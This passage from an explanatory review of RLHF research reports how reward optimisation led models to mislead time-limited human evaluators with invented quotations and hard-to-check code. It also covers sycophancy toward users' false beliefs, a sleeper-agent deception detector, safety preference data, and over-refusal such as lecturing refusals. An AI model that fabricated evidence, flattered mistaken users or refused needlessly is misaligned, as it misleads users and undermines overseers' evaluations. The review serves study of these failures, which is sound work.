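Subtracting the rate of wrong verdicts from the approval rate leaves $c(2T-1)$, where $c$ is the share of outputs that are correct and $T$ is the share of those that evaluators accept. If $c$ stays the same, any change in the difference must come from $T$. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and wrong verdicts by 15.6, so the difference fell by 9.6. The reading model was right about half the time, so evaluators accepted roughly 10 points fewer of its correct answers. By the same calculation, acceptance of correct outputs rose by about 2 points with the Arena reward and barely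 changed for programming. In those two cases, nearly all the increase in wrong verdicts came from evaluators accepting more wrong outputs.

The evaluators didn't get careless. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and ran slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically weaker than the other two because it comes from only ten programmers.

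Evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The reading model invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

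After RLHF, the programs became harder to read and avoided some obvious errors that evaluators usually looked for first. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried. A developer who relied on a few spot checks would therefore have chosen the worse program.

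Time explains much of the gap on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which few people could read in three minutes. Other people had found the right answers with no time limit. Expertise probably matters too on the programming task, because thinking of a test that exposes a subtle bug takes skill as well as time.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct and had people evaluate 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. So RLHF doesn't have to make models more misleading, even when evaluators are short of time.

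But approval rose only slightly in the control, and in some cases it fell. The reward for the reading task depended only on the chosen answer, so it didn't favor better arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Judged by approval alone, the training that left accuracy flat would have seemed to improve the model more than the training that raised accuracy.

### What the reward models could see

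Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from faults in the set-up. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their copy of the reading model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

A review of the code showed that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage during RLHF. The reward models could therefore score an argument on its plausibility but couldn't check it against the text. The paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the paper doesn't discuss what this implies.

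The model under training had a similar problem, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 88% did not. The model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to give convincing answers.

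The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the Arena reward, but they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama-2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues next put the missing-text problems back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage clearly mattered a lot. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Their summary says the missing text caused that pattern entirely, but this run suggests that the new model or the new prompts at least partly explain why it disappeared.

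The critics' retraining also doesn't show whether people would be misled. A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, and Wen and colleagues had found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. The critics ran no human evaluation, so they can't say how often people would have accepted the retrained model's wrong answers. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that its training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

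A longer version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because a person with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. They point out that they never told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for it. They also say that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories cut off long texts in the same way.

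The first point is partly convincing, because raters often judge answers without the evidence, as OpenAI's contractors did on many general questions. But the critics note that in the earlier research that Wen and colleagues drew on, judges without the full passage had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was real. And a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would normally give the model that text.

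The experiment still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. A model trained against a judge unable to check its evidence learned arguments that also persuaded people who could check it but had only three minutes. The experiment is poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported sizes are probably much too high. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Their criticism affects the programming result less, because the reward there was based on actual tests of the code, although only two easy ones.

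### Agreement with a user's mistake

Raters can also favor an answer because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters prefer such answers when the user is wrong.

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the claims that the Sun looks yellow from space and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. In each prompt, a user stated one misconception and asked for a comment. Crowd workers chose between two replies, a correction that explained the mistake and a paragraph that agreed with the misconception. Five workers judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons. The researchers told the workers not to look anything up.

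People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. They also scored the replies with the preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In the hardest group of misconceptions, this model scored the correction above the false reply 55% of the time.

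This was a demanding test. To produce the false replies, Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Wrong answers in ordinary use wouldn't usually be optimized this heavily. But the researchers wanted to know how raters would cope with a highly capable model that set out to please, and more capable models may write comparable replies on the first attempt.

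The form of the correction mattered even more. When it was a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right", the preference model chose the false paragraph 95% of the time. There is some reason for a reward model trained on helpfulness to score a bare contradiction low, since it isn't very helpful. The preference model chose the truthful correction much more often when it included an explanation.

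The gap in this experiment arose because the crowd workers weren't specialists and couldn't check sources. A desire to hear agreement can't have played much part, because the workers choosing the replies weren't the users who held the beliefs. The experiment measures how well people tell a good argument from a misleading one. Users who did hold the beliefs might have been more easily swayed by replies that agreed with them.

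Data from real conversations come closer to that situation. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its earlier assistant. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more authoritative, or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

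$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal, while $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in score split into 23 parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

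No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Being more truthful also helped. A 6-point advantage corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, so a reply with two such advantages would win about 62% of the time. So an agreeable, authoritative reply could beat a more truthful one fairly often, even if raters valued truth as much as either of the other two features.

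GPT-4 assigned the truthfulness labels in this analysis, and nobody checked the replies against sources. The analysis can show that people tended to choose agreement, but not how often they chose it over a correct answer.

Evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them doesn't show that this preference caused sycophancy in the finished models. Sharma and colleagues found that five assistants from 2023 were often sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and only some kinds of sycophancy increased during it. The researchers conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed as well.

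Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models from five families at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so at least sometimes. If the objection named another answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The results suggest that this behaviour comes mostly from turning a base model into an assistant, but they don't isolate human rankings as the cause, because the further training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

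A high sycophancy score is also weak evidence of how users experience the answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how sycophancy is measured and found that researchers don't evaluate how people perceive it. They also found that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user or treating the objection as evidence, which is sometimes the right thing to do.

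### Help for raters

If raters are short of time, giving them more can help, since people with no time limit supplied the correct answers for Wen and colleagues' reading task. But extra time is expensive, and nobody in that experiment judged the RLHF model's arguments without a time limit. With more time, raters might have noticed the invented quotations, or a persuasive argument might still have misled them.

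Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people, which had helped a little in OpenAI's summarisation work. This improves accuracy when most raters are right, but reduces it when most of them make the same error.

Wen and colleagues' figures give a sense of the difference. Suppose each of five evaluators independently accepts a wrong output with probability $F$. The chance that at least three accept it is

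$$F^5 + 5F^4(1-F) + 10F^3(1-F)^2$$

The majority would accept 33% of wrong outputs at the 41.0% rate from before RLHF, and 77% at the 65.1% rate from afterwards. The true figures would differ because real outputs vary in how convincing they are, but adding raters can't fix an error that most people miss.

Another option is to have raters look for particular errors before they give a score. Hosking and colleagues also asked the crowd workers who marked errors for an overall score. Those scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely than scores from people who hadn't seen the list of errors. Some of the improvement may have come just because the same people made both judgements. A checklist also can't make raters give more weight to errors they don't find, and these workers had missed most of the factual ones.

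Sharma and colleagues tried a similar reminder on the preference model. Before each reply it scored, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. When they used the model's scores to choose the best of many replies, the chosen replies were less sycophantic than those picked without the reminder. The preference model therefore already contained some of the information needed to favour true replies, but its scores didn't reflect that information under the ordinary prompt.

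For each of the hardest misconceptions, the researchers had a model that was told to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies, and kept the one the ordinary preference model rated highest. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. A perfect judge, which chose a truthful reply whenever there was one, would have reduced this to about 25%.

Tools that check evidence directly look more promising. The quotation checker mentioned by Chandna and colleagues would have helped readers catch the invented statistics in the open-access example by showing at once that the quotations weren't in the passage. It would help less with real quotations taken out of context, which the RLHF model also used. The students who judged programs could run them, which is a powerful check in principle, but they had to think of the right tests.

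People can rely too much on an explanation from another model when it is convincing but wrong, according to 2023 research by Si and colleagues that Hosking and colleagues cite. Wen and colleagues list several other ways to help raters, including having models write critiques, break a task into parts, or debate each other. They note that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters need most help with.

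"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" tested one automatic detection method, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a certain trigger. On programs from the paper's own RLHF model, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberate deception may fail on errors that became convincing only because convincing outputs earned more reward.

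## What preference data record about safety

Asking raters only which answer is better is a poor way to measure safety. A refusal can be both the safer answer and the less helpful one, so the result depends on how each rater weighs the two. Most prompts also involve no danger, so the rankings would contain little information about safety even if raters always put it first.

### What a rare failure costs in win rate

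Let $q$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $W_o$ a model's win rate on ordinary prompts and $W_d$ its win rate on dangerous ones. The overall win rate is

$$W = (1-q)\,W_o + q\,W_d$$

If 1% of prompts are dangerous, they contribute at most one percentage point to a model's overall win rate. A model that goes from winning half its comparisons on those prompts to losing them all drops by half a point overall. It could offset that drop by raising its win rate on ordinary prompts from 50% to about 50.5%, perhaps with slightly tidier formatting.

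Such a drop would be very hard to detect. With one comparison on each of the 3,196 prompts in OpenAI's InstructGPT test, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Detecting a half-point drop would take about 40,000 comparisons, which would reduce the standard error to a quarter of a point. A separate test on a few dozen dangerous prompts would reveal the same failure.

In everyday use, few comparisons would involve a refusal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two large collections of real conversations and found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one and less than 1% in the other.

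The calculation also assumes that raters vote against the dangerous answer. If they prefer it, a less safe model gains from its failures.

### Anthropic's two sets of comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness instead of asking a single question. Crowd workers chatted with models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible responses at each turn. For the helpfulness set, they requested help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

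Reward models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons or only on the harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other set. On prompts written to provoke harm, a model trained only on helpfulness therefore scored the more harmful response higher more than half the time. Crowd workers judged each pair for either helpfulness or harm, but not both, so the data don't show directly how often the safer response was also the more helpful one. The reward models' results suggest that, on prompts written to provoke harm, it was less than half the time.

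Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons worked much better, especially in large reward models. The researchers tried every mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, and the larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

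They suggest that the reward model first identifies the kind of request and then scores the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of ordinary requests, using no harmful examples to build the measure. In the largest model, a randomly chosen harmful prompt lay farther away than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 85% of the time.

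A model rewarded for both helpfulness and harmlessness can still favour one too much. Early in the project, many of the tuned models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers think they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Refusing a harmful request probably earns a very good score, and a model only has to recognise such requests to learn this, while there is no equally easy way to score well on helpfulness.

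The way the researchers collected the data made this worse. Crowd workers kept choosing the more harmful response, so the conversations got steadily worse and the data contained few examples of a good reply after the first turn. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the user out of it, but their comparisons mostly taught the model what to avoid. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and they advised others to have raters choose the best response instead of the worst.

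### A reward and a cost for the same answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rank the same pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more complete and better organised. A rater can rank the refusal higher for harmlessness and the other answer higher for helpfulness, so the conflict stays visible in the data.

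Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, but only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Some of the disagreement in ordinary preference data may therefore come from asking for a single overall preference. Even so, agreement on harmlessness wasn't very high, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

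The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harm judgements. Writing $y_h$ for the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_\ell$ for the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_\ell)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_\ell\,C(y_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A cost above zero therefore means the model classifies the answer as unsafe, whereas an ordinary reward score has no such threshold.

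Training then maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \mu\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)$$

The researchers choose $d$, which sets how strict the limit is. During training, the weight on harm, $\mu$, rises while the model's answers are too harmful on average and falls once they are within the limit, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness.

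Dai and colleagues applied this method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small Llama model that already followed instructions. The share of its answers to the test prompts that crowd workers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings also rose, by amounts equivalent to beating the original model about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. A model can therefore become less harmful without becoming less helpful, at least when it starts with this much room for improvement.

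The researchers also trained a model on single overall preferences between answers from the first round. It became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. They then tried subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF's adjustable weight. GPT-4 judged these comparisons.

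The limit shares a weakness with a win rate because it also applies to an average. If 19 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −0.45. With $d$ at zero, the model would meet the limit even though one answer in 20 was clearly unsafe. Dai and colleagues had wanted to keep every answer within the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later variants. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that a model is safe enough. RAD addresses rare bad answers more directly by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

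A larger data set from the same university, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), allows another comparison between asking annotators one question and asking them two. The researchers collected both kinds of preference and used them to train three generations of Alpaca models. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

| Starting model | One question: helpfulness | One question: harmlessness | Two questions: helpfulness | Two questions: harmlessness |
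|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate questions did better in every case, but a single question about overall preference also made the models much safer, a more favourable result than Dai and colleagues had found. One likely reason is that the researchers had labelled the type and severity of harm in each answer before raters gave their overall preference. Most prompts were also about harmful subjects, so safety came up far more often than it would in ordinary use. Part of the advantage of separate questions may come from the training method, since only the models trained on separate questions used Safe RLHF.

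### The safer of two unsafe answers

Even a ranking made purely for safety doesn't show whether the preferred answer was safe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of them. In one pair, a user asked how to hide a license plate to take free petrol, and the answer labelled safer suggested hiding the plate in the trunk.

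The same check on 49,388 pairs from the public version of Anthropic's data found the opposite problem. The preferred answer was unsafe in only 6.6% of pairs, but the rejected answer was safe in 87.2%. Many rejected answers lost because they were less helpful, and some were refusals. Across both sets, a safe answer was preferred to an unsafe one in only 11.8% of pairs. One small model classified the answers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two sets is too large to be mostly error. A developer who trained on either set as a plain record of safe and unsafe behaviour would teach the model a different distinction.

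Ranking causes a related problem when both answers are harmless, because one must still be ranked as less safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model in Safe RLHF for this and gives examples of safe answers that the model scored as unsafe. It proposes training on a separate label for each answer. The criticism is a bit too strong, because Dai and colleagues also used safety labels, which let two harmless answers both score below zero while keeping their order. In their tests, however, the cost model put 4% to 15% of answers on the wrong side of zero.

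Training a reward model only on which answer won also discards information about severity. Ji and colleagues defined minor harm as harm a person can recover from without outside help. In their scheme, moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs a professional or the government to step in, while severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time. A standard ranking loss gives the same weight to a pair of answers that differ by an insult as to a pair that differ by instructions for mass violence.

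A toxicity score doesn't supply the missing safety information. Perspective API, which mostly measures politeness, detected only 11% of the unsafe examples in Ji and colleagues' labelled data.

### Votes on refusals

Users who choose their own prompts may have different priorities from paid raters following safety guidelines. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that drive people's choices without specifying those features in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal representation of a text into features that people can often interpret. They distinguish between the preferences a data set can measure and those its raters express. For example, a data set in which both answers always comply contains no information about refusals.

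On Arena, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Some of these votes may be reasonable, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests, but others reward a model for answering requests it should refuse. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the Arena data and found that this made the resulting model 37% safer without loss in general performance. The unsafe preferences therefore seem to be separable from the rest of what a model learns from the votes.

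"User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues" found a similar pattern in users' replies to model answers. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, and when the researchers read them, they found that users often praised the model for complying with an improper request. Many were trying to get around its safety training and praised the model to encourage it. A developer who treated this praise as a sign of quality would reward the behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent. But refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere in the data, so they weren't a major source of complaints.

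How a model refuses also affects people's preferences. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of handling a request and found that people reacted worst to a direct refusal and least badly to partial compliance. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies, which similarly found that people generally prefer a refusal with an explanation and some alternatives over a bare refusal. People may therefore vote against a refusal because of how the model refused, so two refusals that withhold the same dangerous information could have quite different win rates.

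### Whether ratings of harm are stable opinions

Asking about harm separately helps only if people have an opinion to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have none. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when a study of political opinion asked people the same question months apart and found that many gave essentially random answers. People may answer out of politeness, or make up a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

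The researchers propose four checks on whether a rating reflects a settled view. A rater should give similar scores to the same item on different occasions, to two wordings of the same item, and to the same items in a different order. The rater's views on related items should also be consistent with each other. The researchers applied the first two checks to existing data.

PRISM is a data set in which people from many countries scored chatbots' replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 pairs, the exchanges were identical. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no real preference and 14 to preferences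 made up on the spot. One of the 14 involved a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

Researchers checked the consistency of harm ratings using PluriHarms, in which 100 people had rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. They judged that three pairs of prompts meant the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same kind of sabotage. With only three pairs, one confusing prompt could account for a good part of the result.

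The inconsistency did not average out. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the others. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's abstract, removing these raters also moved average ratings by over 13 points, but in the results section that figure is the gap between the two groups. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

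A consistent rater can still have poor judgement. Someone who gives every prompt a harm score between 95 and 100 will look very strict, and also very consistent because their scores have little room to vary. This may explain some of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

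Inattention probably doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they remained among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen such people out in advance. The researchers accept that people's preferences are probably steadier when they choose between two concrete answers, especially when one is clearly better, than when they rate how harmful something is.

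In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) worry that real differences in values get treated as noise. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself, and they think data sets should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake. They cite an analysis of two preference data sets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. They want developers to publish each rater's choices, not just the majority's, and to recruit raters who reflect the population that the model will serve. When a system has to reach one decision, they suggest recording the minority view, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

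Both arguments can be right, because Ghafouri and colleagues mainly studied raters who gave inconsistent answers, while Xu and colleagues are concerned with disagreement between raters. A developer could tell the two apart by giving each rater a few items twice. But the arguments conflict over what to do next. Removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms makes the remaining group stricter about harm, so a step that looks like cleaning the data also changes the safety standard.

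Balancing raters by age, sex or country may not preserve much of their disagreement. In *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 100,000 human comparisons of AI models by Prolific, a company that supplies raters to researchers, demographics explained only about 1% of how people judged. Participants talked about whatever they liked, so the figure may be different for questions about harm. Participants were also asked about trust and ethics separately from the overall winner, so the results can show when those judgments differ.

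### Written rules and graded refusals

Developers have partly stopped relying on raters to decide what is safe. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another paper from Anthropic, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but trained for harmlessness using a language model's judgements, guided by written principles. This made the standard explicit and easier to change. It also meant that whoever writes the principles, rather than crowd workers, decides what counts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their concern still applies, because the principles rest on human judgements that may be just as unstable.

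Developers have also moved away from simply answering or refusing each request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways that models refuse, cites "From hard refusals to safe-completions", a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI. The subtitle of Yuan's paper refers to "output-centric" safety training, which means judging whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request sounds dangerous. Under such a policy, a model could explain the general chemistry behind a question but leave out details that would help someone cause harm.

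*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives an example of a written scale for this kind of judgement. A language model grades each response from 1 to 5:

| Grade | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Answers directly |
| 2 | Hedges, leaves out key details, or declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative |
| 3 | Clearly refuses, with little explanation or alternative |
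| 4 | Refuses mainly by citing policy or safety rules |
| 5 | Also refuses safe related requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation |

A pairwise comparison shows only whether a response won or lost, whatever its grade, while the scale distinguishes a useful partial answer from a flat refusal, and a flat refusal from a lecture. The training method also uses a rule to discourage needless refusals. On harmless prompts, it averages a general reward model's score with one from a language model that checks whether the response was a refusal. The general reward model still contributes half the reward, but developers no longer rely on it alone to detect refusals.

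Some evidence suggests that people would prefer models trained this way. Raters in the Safe RLHF experiment preferred the safer model on both criteria, and partial compliance did better than direct refusal in the user study in "Let Them Down Easy!". But that user study compared styles of response, not models before and after rule-based training. It also suggests that approval is a poor test of whether a model refuses the right requests. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' judgments of how ethically appropriate a response was, while whether the user meant harm explained 0.04%.

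## What theory predicts when a model is trained on rankings

A model trained on rankings doesn't give each kind of answer in proportion to how often raters preferred it. If raters choose one kind of answer 62 times in 100, the trained model may give that kind nearly every time. A short formula explains why and shows when the same training makes a behaviour rarer.

### How training reweights a model's answers

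Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and suppose that training finds the best possible model for it. For each prompt $x$, the probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}, \qquad Z_x(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

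Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model that reinforcement learning starts from, usually the SFT model in practice. This is the same reweighting by $e^{\beta r}$ that emulated fine-tuning uses, and $Z$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. A 1-point difference in score changes the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^\beta$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 2$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 10$. Training of this kind only moves probability between answers the model could already give.

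Now let $g(x,y)$ measure some behaviour. For example, it could be 1 if the answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The paper's main theorem gives the change in the average of $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The covariance is positive when $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ tend to be high together, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it tend to have higher $e^{\beta r}$ than those that don't. The reason for the higher reward makes no difference. If answers that endorse false beliefs also tend to be warmer, and raters like warmth, training will make endorsement more common even if no rater cared whether an answer endorsed a false belief.

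For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the theorem becomes a comparison of two averages:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those answers, and $m_0$ is the average among the rest.

### A preference of 62 to 38

Suppose a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. Raters prefer endorsement to correction 62 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of $\log(62/38)$, or about 0.5. For simplicity, let every endorsement score 0.5 and every correction 0.

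The odds of endorsement start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At $\beta = 2$, training multiplies them by $e^{2\times 0.5}$, about 2.7, which raises the odds to 1.16 and the endorsement rate to 54%. At $\beta = 10$, the multiplier is $e^5$, about 148, and the rate rises to 98%. The theorem gives the same result. At $\beta = 2$, $m_1$ is 2.72, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.52, so the endorsement rate rises by 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

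If raters prefer the correction by the same margin, the gap is −0.5 and training reduces endorsement instead.

| Optimisation strength | Endorsement rate if raters prefer endorsement, 62 to 38 | Endorsement rate if raters prefer correction, 62 to 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 54% | 14% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 98% | 0.3% |

Under this theory, then, training on rankings doesn't necessarily make models less honest. A slight preference for correction would nearly eliminate the endorsements, even though 38% of raters' choices went the other way.

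These strengths aren't extreme. InstructGPT used a strength of 50, at which the formula turns a preference of only 52.5 to 47.5 into an endorsement rate of 98%. The real rate would probably be much lower, because the formula assumes that training continues until no further gain is possible, and OpenAI stopped after about eight rounds per prompt.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is already sure of the facts has little to amplify, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. But unless endorsement is extremely rare, this confidence only protects the model from light training. A model that endorses the belief 1% of the time would do so 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 60% of the time at $\beta = 10$.

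In practice, answers of the same kind get different scores, and under strong training the highest-scoring ones matter most. The researchers show that this can reverse the direction of change. Suppose all endorsements score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are outstanding and score 2. Starting from 30%, the endorsement rate rises to 67% at $\beta = 2$, then falls to 22% at $\beta = 5$ because the outstanding corrections now have most of the probability. If a few false answers are exceptionally persuasive, the rate can instead fall first and then rise. A developer who sees no harm from light training therefore can't assume that heavier training will be safe.

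### When the learned reward favours agreement

The next step is to work out which preferences among raters produce a reward that favours agreement. Take every pairing of an endorsing answer $y_1$ with a correcting answer $y_0$, weighted by how often the starting model gives each, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

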